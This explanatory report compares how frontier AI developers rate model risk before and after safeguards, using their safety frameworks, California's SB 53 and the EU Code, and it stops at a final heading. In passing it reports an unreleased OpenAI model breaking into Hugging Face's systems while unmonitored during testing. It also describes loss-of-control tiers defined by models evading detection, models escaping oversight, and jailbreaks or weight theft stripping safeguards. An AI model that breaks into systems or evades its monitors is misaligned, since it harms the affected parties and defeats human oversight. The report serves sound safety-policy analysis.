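# How frontier AI developers rate risks before and after safeguards, and whether benefits may offset harms

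## What it means to rate a risk before and after safeguards

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a new model, they test whether it could help someone do severe harm, for example by guiding a person with little training through making a biological weapon. If the tests suggest that it could, the developer would add safeguards before release. It would train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type and what they get back, and perhaps restrict who can open an account. The developer can therefore rate the model's risk without these safeguards and again with them, when the risk is presumably lower. It has to decide which rating should determine whether it releases the model.

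Most of the large developers now explain in public documents, usually called safety frameworks, how they rate risks before and after safeguards. They differ on how to make each rating and on what a model's risk may be compared with. There is also a dispute about whether benefits may offset harms. For example, a model that could help one poisoner could also help thousands of pharmacologists, and some people think a developer should be free to weigh that benefit against the harm.

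### Risk and capability

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and the EU's AI Act defines it similarly. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary companion to the Act, commit to estimating both for each large-scale danger they identify. They may give the estimate in words, as a grid (an "unlikely" probability against a "high" impact, for example), or in numbers.

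With figures, the simplest combination is a product. The yearly chance of an event times the number of people it would kill gives the expected deaths per year. This is convenient, but it loses information. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that kills 1,000 people comes to one expected death, and so does the certain death of one person, yet a government planning for emergencies would treat the two very differently. In the UK's National Risk Register, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, an event counts as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. (The Forum is an industry body to which all four companies named above belong.)

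A model's capability is what it can do when a skilled user tries to get the most out of it. Its risk also depends on who can use it. A model that could design a pathogen poses little risk on a well-guarded computer that only three vetted researchers can use, but much more on a public website. Risk also depends on how many people want to do the harm, what else they would need besides the model, and how well hospitals or network defenders would cope.

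Developers nevertheless rely heavily on capability because they can test it. A capability threshold describes a level of ability at which a developer treats a model as able to cause severe harm without added safeguards. A typical threshold in biology describes a model that could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. A model that crosses a threshold may need closer assessment and stronger protection, though the Forum points out that harm is not certain. The Forum also explains why few developers quantify the risk itself. Nuclear engineers can often use historical failure rates for components, but AI developers have no such record, so their estimates are mostly verbal, and any numbers they give tend to come from expert judgment. In practice, developers often use a capability rating in place of a rating of risk without safeguards.

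### A worked example

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from a model. Examples include refusal training, monitoring, limits on access, and protection of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces, which a thief would need to run a copy). Many documents call safeguards "mitigations". Gross risk, also called inherent or pre-mitigation risk, is the risk a model would pose with no safeguards. Residual risk, also called net or post-mitigation risk, is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

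The following example is invented, and none of its numbers describes a real model. With the model on the market and no safeguards, there is a 1 in 50 chance each year that someone uses it to carry out an attack that kills 1,000 people. The gross risk is therefore 1/50 × 1,000, or 20 expected deaths a year. The developer adds safeguards that stop 95% of attempts. One attempt in 20 still gets through, the yearly chance falls to 1 in 1,000, and the residual risk is 1 expected death. Other assumptions about the safeguards give other results:

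| Share of attempts stopped | Yearly chance of the attack | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 50 | 20 |
| 80% | 1 in 250 | 4 |
| 95% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 99% | 1 in 5,000 | 0.2 |

If safeguards stop a share *e* of attempts, the residual risk is the gross risk times (1 − *e*). The developer has to estimate *e*. If it estimates 95% when the true figure is 80%, it understates the residual risk by a factor of four.

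The estimate of residual risk also becomes more sensitive to error as safeguards improve. At 95%, an error of one percentage point means that 6% of attempts get through instead of 5%, which raises the residual risk by a fifth. At 99%, the same error doubles it. A developer that claims very strong safeguards therefore needs better evidence than one that claims moderate ones. Using the middle estimate can also understate the expected harm. A developer that thought 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely should expect about 1.7 deaths a year, which is more than the 95% estimate implies, because the 80% case raises the average more than the 99% case lowers it.

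The table's figures also depend on an unstated assumption that an attacker gives up after one failure. If he can try ten times, and each try has an independent 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, he has about a 40% chance of getting past them at least once, and the expected deaths come to about 8. Safeguards that stop 95% of attempts would therefore stop only about 60% of such attackers.

Any error in the gross figure also changes the residual figure in the same proportion. If the true chance without safeguards were 1 in 25, every number in the last column would double. The residual rating therefore has two sources of error, one more than the gross rating.

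A developer can allow for such errors with a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the estimated risk and the acceptable limit. If the limit in the example were 2 expected deaths a year and the estimate were 1, the risk would stay within the limit as long as the safeguards were at least 90% effective. Signatories of the EU Code must keep such a margin. In setting it, they must consider that people may get around the safeguards or switch them off, that testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do, and that the model may improve after the assessment.

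The acceptance decision is the developer's formal judgment that the residual risk is low enough to continue development or release. Some developers support it with a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

All of this assumes that the developer keeps control of the model, which it does not when it releases the weights openly. Anyone can then download them, and the developer can no longer enforce safeguards on the copies. In the example, if an attacker removes the refusal training and runs the model on his own machine, *e* falls close to zero and the residual risk rises back towards 20 expected deaths. Theft of the weights would have the same effect, which is why developers count security among the safeguards.

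### Marginal risk and netting

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond the risk from other available models and tools. If the attackers in half of the cases in the example would have succeeded anyway with a rival's model, the unguarded release adds 10 of the 20 expected deaths.

A risk rating depends on what the developer compares the model with. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, includes one such comparison in its definition of "catastrophic risk". The definition excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose AI model), according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. A developer can therefore cite a textbook as the other source, but not a competitor's chatbot.

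Netting means subtracting a model's expected benefits from its expected harms and judging only the difference. Suppose, still in the invented example, that the model's help with medical research would save 3 lives a year. The net result would be a gain of 2 lives a year if safeguards are 95% effective, but a loss of 1 if they are 80% effective. The benefit figure is also uncertain, and the people the research saves may not be the people an attack would kill.

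Marginal risk and netting are easy to confuse because both lower the number a developer started with. A marginal rating counts only the harm a model adds beyond what would have occurred anyway, so it could be low even for a model with no benefits. Netting subtracts benefits from harm, which means a model that adds a great deal of harm can still get a favourable rating if its benefits are large enough.

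### How developers came to publish safety frameworks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and companies began publishing such policies that September, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came first. The British government, which was preparing to host the first AI Safety Summit, then encouraged developers to publish their policies before the event. Its *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) listed possible practices, including committing in advance to safeguards at each risk threshold and then carrying out a "residual risk assessment" to check whether those safeguards were enough. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework before the end of the year, with separate scores for a model before and after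 mitigation, as passages in an earlier edition of METR's survey show.

At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed on 21 May 2024 to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Those without a framework undertook to publish one before a further summit in France in early 2025. The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), draw on both ratings. Companies are to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They are to develop or deploy a model further only if "they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", and in the extreme not to develop or deploy it at all. The commitments are voluntary. Companies do the assessing themselves and may define their thresholds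 by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of the release. That latitude helps explain why the later frameworks differ so much. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies. All twelve covered safeguards on deployment, while nine had capability thresholds and nine stated conditions for halting a release.

California then made these documents a legal requirement for some developers. Its governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law's main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a set amount of computing power. These developers must publish a framework, comply with it, and publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law sets the threshold for catastrophe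 at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, which is well below the British register's threshold.

The EU's AI Act obliges makers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, and the Code of Practice gives them a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way. A signatory has to adopt a framework and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the underlying duties apply from 2 August 2025 and are enforced from 2 August 2026.

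### What to measure, what to disclose and what to permit

People who argue about gross and residual ratings often have different decisions in mind. A developer has to decide what to measure, what to tell others, and what result would allow it to go ahead, and a good answer to one of these questions may not be a good answer to the others.

There is a practical case for testing a model without its safeguards even if nobody will ever use it that way. The British government's 2023 list recommended giving outside testers versions without safety mitigations, because testing these shows what could happen if users bypass the mitigations or someone steals the model. A developer can accept that reasoning and still base its release decision on its rating of the risk that remains after safeguards.

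Under SB 53 the public gets summaries, while under the EU Code the AI Office gets a fuller report. In that report, the developer compares the risk with safeguards in place against the risk when the model is "fully elicited", meaning that testers have drawn out all it can do. This is close to comparing a residual rating (after safeguards) with a gross rating (before them). Companies that report on their environmental and social impacts face a similar choice about whether to assess a harm as it stood before or after they acted. A rule about what they must report does not by itself forbid anything.

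The decision to accept a risk belongs at the stage where a developer decides whether to proceed. The Seoul signatories tied that decision to residual risk. Signatories of the EU Code may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable, and they must write down and justify their criteria. California requires developers to describe the thresholds they use but lets them choose where to set them.

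Separating these decisions resolves some apparent disagreements. A critic can want developers to publish gross ratings without wanting to ban every model with a high one. A developer who argues that a model's benefits justify releasing it is making a claim about whether release should be allowed. In the invented example, the 3 lives that the model saves might be a reason to accept 1 expected death, but the measured risk is still 1 expected death, and readers could not see that risk in a report that gave only the net gain of 2 lives.

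METR observed in March 2025 that there was no consensus on how much residual risk is acceptable, nor a clear framework for working it out. The British list had mentioned one test from other industries, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". It had also advised developers to consider a model's potential benefits when assessing its risks, but had not explained how. The Frontier Model Forum lists weighing benefits against harms among its open questions, and holds that final decisions on such trade-offs require public debate and suitable governance structures as well as developers' own judgment.

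## Rating a model as if it had no safeguards

### The case for rating gross risk first

Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI start their assessments with the unprotected model, even though the public will use a version with refusals and filters. The main reason is that a model can lose its safeguards and keep its abilities, either because someone steals the weights or because users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past refusal training. After such a failure, the model poses some or all of its gross risk.

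A gross rating also shows how much depends on the safeguards. The invented model's gross risk of 20 expected deaths a year falls to 1 once safeguards are in place. A weaker model with no safeguards and a gross risk of 1 would have the same residual risk, and a regulator who saw only the residual figures would treat the two alike. But if thieves took both sets of weights, expected deaths from the stronger model would rise towards 20 a year, while those from the weaker one would stay at about 1. The stronger model's developer has to keep its safeguards working for as long as anyone uses the model, and has much more reason to spend money on security.

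Developers also choose a model's safeguards based on what they think it can do, so a wrong estimate can leave it without one it needs. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed, so developers have a financial reason to reserve it for models they consider dangerous. A formal gross rating would have helped only if it had been more accurate than the estimate OpenAI relied on.

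Rating a model as if it had no safeguards is useful even though nobody plans to sell it that way. The Hugging Face breach happened before any release, and developers routinely run models with reduced safeguards internally to test them. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, there is growing evidence that models from leading developers can plan and carry out attacks, particularly when safeguards are lowered.

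### How Meta assigns a level

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability.

Meta starts with the catastrophes it wants to prevent, such as the spread of known medium-impact biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. With the help of experts, it then identifies threat scenarios, which are specific ways a model could help cause a catastrophe. For each scenario, it lists the abilities the model would need and designs tests for them.

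The testers typically use a version of the model from before Meta added safeguards. They may train it further so that it never refuses, and they give it software tools for working through long tasks. Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk then use the results to assign one of three risk levels.

| Level | What the model could do | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Contribute substantially to a threat scenario if development continues, or be essential to one after deployment in a way that Meta cannot mitigate in the planned setting | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are acceptable, and deploy only if safeguards reduce the risk to Moderate or lower |
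| High | Contribute substantially to a threat scenario after deployment | Deploy only if safeguards reduce the risk to Moderate or lower |
| Moderate or lower | Show some relevant abilities, but not contribute substantially to any threat scenario | Deploy |

In the cybersecurity tests, for example, testers begin with simple hacking challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, and score the model on whether it succeeds within ten attempts. If its success rate is below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta rates it Moderate or lower and does not need to test it further. If the rate reaches 75% in any category, that does not show the model is dangerous, so Meta rates it High only provisionally and holds back deployment until it has run harder tests. A model would be rated High if, in one of these harder tests, it took over a realistic corporate network from start to finish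 without setting off standard alarms.

Meta can still release a model rated High if it shows that its safeguards bring the model down to Moderate or lower. Either of the two officers who assigned the level can then approve deployment. The framework's illustrative standard for biology uses BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical range of attacks. A model could therefore meet the standard while giving unsafe answers to as many as 60% of the requests made under attack. Meta also requires strong additional evidence that the safeguards withstand attack, and it may raise the percentages for more capable models. Still, a strict rating before safeguards offers limited protection if the standard for lowering it is lenient.

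In Meta's first version, from February 2025, a Critical rating meant "Stop" and a High rating meant "Do not release". Both ratings now allow the company to proceed with sufficient safeguards. Meta also made the two levels easier to reach. The main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that the model was the essential controlling factor in the outcome. Now a model only has to contribute substantially, meaning that it is a material factor. Meta should therefore rate more models High or Critical than it would have under the old wording.

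Meta has also committed to publishing a preparedness report for each frontier release, whether or not it releases the weights. The report should give the model's risk level before safeguards and the test results that support it. It should also describe the safeguards and justify Meta's rating of the residual risk, which would show readers how much Meta thinks the safeguards have reduced the risk. Meta may redact trade secrets and other information, but it must explain why as far as it safely can. It must also update the report promptly if circumstances change materially, for instance if it decides to release the weights of a previously closed model.

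### How Google uses capability levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) calls the equivalent stage the "inherent risk assessment". It has two kinds of capability threshold. At a Critical Capability Level, a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Tracked Capability Levels, which are new in this version, apply to harm that is significant but not severe.

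For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches Google's Critical level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. It reaches the Tracked level if its help creates a material risk of smaller but still significant attacks. Google also has Critical levels for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and a Tracked level for models that might be able to escape human oversight. It describes the manipulation level as exploratory.

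Before first releasing a new frontier model externally, Google runs "early warning evaluations" based on specific threat scenarios. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each Critical level, because a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches an alert threshold, Google studies it more closely and prepares a response plan, which will usually include safeguards. For later versions of the same model, Google first checks whether the model's abilities have increased materially. It repeats the full assessment only if the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

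If a model is below every Critical and Tracked level, Google treats its risk as acceptable for further development and release, reasoning that it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to the harms in question. If the model has reached a level, Google adds safeguards and assesses the residual risk, and it also makes a safety case if the level is Critical. A model that the inherent risk assessment places below every level therefore needs no residual rating under this framework. Google applies other safety practices to such models, but if the tests miss a dangerous ability, no later stage of the framework is certain to detect it before release.

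Google also uses the capability level to recommend how well developers should protect a model's weights. It adapts a scale from RAND, a research institute, on which higher numbers mean protection against more capable thieves. For the weapons, cyber and manipulation levels, it recommends a standard designed to deal with insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It recommends level 4, two steps higher, for a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a comparable cost. It makes sense to base security on the rating without safeguards, since a thief who strips out the other safeguards gets the model's full abilities.

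### OpenAI's thresholds and tiers

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, replaced the four-level scorecard of 2023 with two capability thresholds, which OpenAI applies to three areas. A model crosses the High threshold if it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model crosses the Critical threshold if it creates a meaningful risk of a kind of threat that has no ready precedent.

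| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole production process with lab equipment and no human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
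| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher would | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best software tools available. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. OpenAI runs automated tests first, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. The committee can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies by outside testers. It is not bound by the scores and can consider how reliable the tests are.

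A model that crosses the High threshold needs strong security during development and, in biology and cybersecurity, safeguards against misuse before external release. One that crosses the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The 2025 text contains no standard for safeguards at that level, and OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified one.

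When OpenAI published this version, it could still justify its releases by gross ratings alone. It reported that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A reader who accepted the test results did not have to trust the safeguards. OpenAI now has to rely on safeguards to justify releasing its strongest models, one of which it rated Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026.

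In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the blogger ailabwatch found the second version clearer than the first about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objected that the sections on safeguards don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that they work, so the document is not much of a commitment. This matters more once models start crossing the framework's thresholds.

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document sets three tiers for each of cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. In the first two areas, Tier 2 closely repeats the Preparedness Framework's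 High threshold and Tier 3 its Critical threshold, while Tier 1 covers weaker forms of help. The loss-of-control tiers combine general ability with stealth. A Tier 2 model, for example, roughly matches a human expert on complex tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection. OpenAI has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, which it thinks developers may manage better by monitoring use after release than by testing models beforehand.

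The newer OpenAI document sets a much lower threshold for harm than the older one. In line with Californian law, it counts an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the older one refers to thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. Yet OpenAI kept the old capability descriptions almost unchanged in the upper tiers. A model in Tier 1 for cyberattacks may already give material technical help to active operations that use known methods, so it could conceivably contribute to a billion-dollar loss without reaching Tier 2.

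### Why capability is not likelihood

A capability threshold describes what a model could do, but the likelihood of harm also depends on how many people would try to cause it. Suppose ten people a year would attempt the attack in the invented example, and the unprotected model gives each a 1 in 500 chance of success. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year is then about 2%. If a hundred people would attempt it, the chance is about 18%. The model's abilities, and therefore its capability rating, would be the same in both cases, but the gross risk is about nine times as high in the second.

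OpenAI first asks whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, then separately considers how likely severe harm is in the planned deployment, given its safeguards. Google's definitions come closer to describing risk because they refer to expected harm, which depends on probability as well as severity. But its early warning tests measure abilities, so the probability has to come from threat modelling and expert judgment.

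The likelihood of harm from loss of control depends partly on how the model tends to behave. A model may be able to deceive the people monitoring it but rarely do so. Meta therefore tests for tendencies such as deception as well as abilities, and notes that a model that could theoretically contribute to a threat may not be likely to do so once deployed.

The distinction between capability and likelihood matters less when the capability rating is low, because a model that gives attackers no real help adds little risk however many attackers there are. A low rating is therefore good evidence of low gross risk if the tests are sound, although a high rating does not establish how large the risk is. This difference supports Google's decision to accept models below all its levels without further assessment.

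Rating a model as if it had no safeguards covers only the threats that a developer has chosen to test. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific dangers that someone has already named and can measure. OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if it is also severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not meet the definition of severe harm, and handles it through other policies. Google has a Critical level for manipulation, so a highly manipulative model could cross a threshold at Google but not under OpenAI's framework, which has no such threshold.

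### Where safeguards affect the gross rating

None of the three systems rates models purely as if they had no safeguards. Meta's Critical level is the clearest example. Meta describes its levels as assessments of risk before safeguards, but it can rate a model Critical because the model would be essential to a threat scenario and would pose a risk that "cannot be mitigated" in the planned setting. To decide whether a risk can be mitigated, the two officers must consider which safeguards would work.

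Meta might give different ratings to two identical copies of a model that, without safeguards, would be essential to a biological attack. It might rate one copy High if it planned to offer it through its own website, where it can filter requests and close accounts, because it would expect the safeguards to hold. It might rate the other Critical if it planned to release the weights, because users could remove the safeguards. If the ratings are meant to guide how Meta handles a model, it is reasonable for the release plan to affect them. But someone comparing published ratings could not assume that a High model is less capable than a Critical one.

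Meta's wording allows it to deploy a Critical model if safeguards reduce the risk to Moderate or lower, but a model can be rated Critical because safeguards cannot reduce its risk. Meta would presumably have to wait for better safeguards before deploying such a model, or change its release plan, perhaps by keeping the weights private or admitting only vetted users. This problem does not arise when a model is rated Critical because it is dangerous during development.

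How hard testers try to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities also depends on how the developer plans to release it. Meta and OpenAI both mention training a model further on dangerous tasks when they plan to release its weights, and Meta also does this when customers will be able to train the model themselves. A closed model may not get this extra training, but a thief who stole its weights could do it, and theft is one of the main reasons for having a gross rating. A closed model's gross rating may therefore understate the risk from theft.

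Google can sometimes judge residual risk before, or instead of, assessing inherent risk. It may skip the full tests for a small release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its internal reviewers consider the residual risk acceptable. In addition, a model reaches one of Google's Critical levels for AI research when it "has been used" to speed up AI development and progress has accelerated substantially as a result. Google could not establish that by testing a new model that nobody had used yet.

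Gross ratings also need a baseline for measuring how much a model helps. Google compares its misuse levels with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021. Because these baselines are fixed, a model's capability rating does not fall when a competitor releases a similar model.

### The state of OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Much of the document dated from 2023, and the company's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds. Earlier that month, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for its forthcoming model Astra and had paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This is a cautious use of a gross rating,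 since the company acted before it was sure the model had crossed the threshold.

In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it does not seem to have done so. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating under the existing framework in *Path to Astra* and linked to the 2025 version. On 18 November, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from research through internal use to public release. It does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by then, which would leave the April 2025 version in force, together with the legal framework of May 2026.

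According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies across the industry to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to exceed a set capability limit. They would base the limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other tests. Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity is also less directly related to particular harms than the current thresholds are. A score might show that a model had become more capable in general, but a developer would still need separate tests to find out whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

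## Rating the risk that remains

### The case for deciding on residual risk

The public is exposed to the model as released, with its refusals, filters and account checks. A release rule based on gross risk would not count these safeguards. The model in the invented example has a gross risk of 20 expected deaths a year and a residual risk of 1. Suppose another company offers a weaker model with no safeguards, so its gross and residual risk are both 2. A regulator that banned every model with a gross risk above 5 would ban the first model and allow the second, although the second would cause twice as many expected deaths.

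A limit on risk before safeguards would also give developers little reason to build good safeguards, since stopping 99% of attacks instead of 80% would not get a banned model released. The ban would probably cover more models each year. Abilities that help someone make a pathogen also help researchers develop vaccines, so many of the most useful models would exceed the limit. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it noted that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability.

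Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from building AI depends on what developers do, including which safeguards they add and how they test them. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

A sound residual rating already includes the chance that safeguards fail, so that chance alone is not a reason to prefer gross ratings. Suppose thieves have a 2% chance each year of taking the invented model's weights, and the risk returns to 20 expected deaths in a year when they succeed. The residual risk is then 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 20, or about 1.4 expected deaths a year. The case for residual ratings depends on a reliable estimate of how often safeguards fail, and OpenAI has already abandoned one way of making that estimate.

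### OpenAI's two scores

OpenAI (2023) adopted its first Preparedness Framework as a "Beta" version on 18 December 2023. The framework covered cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In each area, OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical both before and after safeguards, and record both ratings on a scorecard.

Testers were to run the same evaluations on the model with and without safeguards, looking for the worst case each time. The first score would come from versions without safeguards, including some that OpenAI had trained specifically for the misuse in question, and the second would come from the model with safeguards. OpenAI planned to run the tests throughout training, and whenever the effective computing power used to train a model more than doubled.

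| Score | Rating | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Before safeguards | High or critical | OpenAI strengthens security against theft of the model |
| Before safeguards | Critical | OpenAI also needs dependable evidence that the model will not begin critical-risk tasks unless someone tells it to |
| After safeguards | Low or medium | OpenAI may release the model |
| After safeguards | High | OpenAI may keep developing the model but not release it |
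| After safeguards | Critical | OpenAI may only do work that makes the model safer |

A model could therefore be rated critical before safeguards and still be released to the public, provided it was rated medium or low afterwards. In the weapons category, a medium model could still meaningfully help existing experts make a known weapon, whereas a high one could help anyone with basic training in a relevant field. OpenAI considered the risk from experts limited because they already had much of the knowledge.

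Anyone who knew a model's second score could tell whether the rule allowed OpenAI to release it. OpenAI said that qualified, independent third parties would audit the evaluations and safeguards, but it admitted that its definitions of the levels were speculative.

### Why OpenAI removed them

The second version of the framework, from April 2025, has no post-safeguard score. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the scorecard was replaced by Capabilities Reports, which assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Separate Safeguards Reports cover how the company will protect the model and check that the protection works. OpenAI's change log for the new framework calls the old method "the flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model".

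A capability test gives the model a set of dangerous tasks. A model that refuses them all would score close to zero whether an attacker would need months or only an afternoon to get past its refusals, so the score would not measure how hard the safeguards are to bypass. The test could look for the worst case, as OpenAI intended, but it would then have to test the safeguards themselves.

Many safeguards, such as identity checks, human reviewers and account bans, also operate outside the model. They do not change the answers it gives in a test, so repeating the test does not measure how much they reduce risk. The Beta framework counted limiting release to trusted parties as a potentially effective safeguard, even though the model could have given the same answers to a trusted customer and a terrorist.

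OpenAI's reason for the change was sound, but the change left outsiders with less information. OpenAI used to rate risk before and after safeguards on the same scale, which showed how much difference it thought the safeguards made, and it fixed the maximum rating for release in advance. It now has no published scale for residual risk. OpenAI said it dropped the words "low" and "medium" because those levels had not been operationally involved in its work, which is surprising because "medium" had been the highest level at which it could release a model.

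OpenAI also weakened its promise of outside audits. It now says it will have third parties test capabilities or safeguards if it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testing is available.

### How OpenAI judges its safeguards now

OpenAI first lists the plausible ways a planned release could lead to severe harm. For each, it chooses safeguards, a way to measure how well they work, and a level of effectiveness they must reach. It considers malicious users separately from misaligned models, which could cause harm without anyone asking them to.

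OpenAI can argue that malicious users are not a serious danger because they cannot get the dangerous help they want, or because monitors would catch them before they did an unacceptable amount of harm. It can also restrict access to the model and argue that the people who have access will not misuse it. Each known and plausible route to severe harm needs at least one such argument. For a misaligned model, arguments include that it cannot act alone for long enough to cause severe harm, that overseers would stop it, and that it lacks the computer access it would need.

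The Safeguards Report covers the routes to harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, any notable limitations and an assessment of residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal review committee, then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considers the safeguards, the model's capability level, the threat and the baseline risk from other companies' models. It may recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or different release conditions.

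OpenAI does not define "sufficiently" as a probability or a number of deaths. One committee member might accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a severe attack and another might accept no more than 1 in 100,000, and both could be applying the test in good faith. The effectiveness levels for individual safeguards may well be numerical, but OpenAI chooses them during the process, and an outsider cannot work out from them how much total risk the company would accept.

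The advisory group's independence is also limited. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone he designates) appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair. Leadership decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and can do so without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The group is also supposed to keep any further measures it recommends as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, which may discourage it from recommending a long delay.

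One Safeguards Report can cover many releases. OpenAI repeats the process only if a new release might pose a risk that no existing report addresses, or if a change such as releasing the weights means the old report no longer applies. This avoids duplicate work, but an overestimate in one report could affect several later models.

### What Google and Meta require

When Google assesses residual risk, it requires a safety case only for models at a Critical level. It makes sense to demand more evidence for more dangerous models. If a developer overestimates the effectiveness of its safeguards by ten percentage points, it underestimates the remaining risk by 2 expected deaths a year when the gross risk is 20 deaths a year, but by only 0.2 when the gross risk is 2.

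Meta's procedure is closer to OpenAI's old scorecard because it uses the same scale before and after safeguards. Its example standard for biology is a safe response rate of 80%, or 40% under attack.

However, these refusal rates do not measure the level of risk. To work out expected deaths from the 40% figure, Meta would need to know how many people would attack the model, how often they would try again, and how much the unsafe answers would help them. A model could pass the refusal test and still pose an unacceptable risk if its few unsafe answers supplied the step that attackers could not manage alone.

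### Reviews during training and internal use

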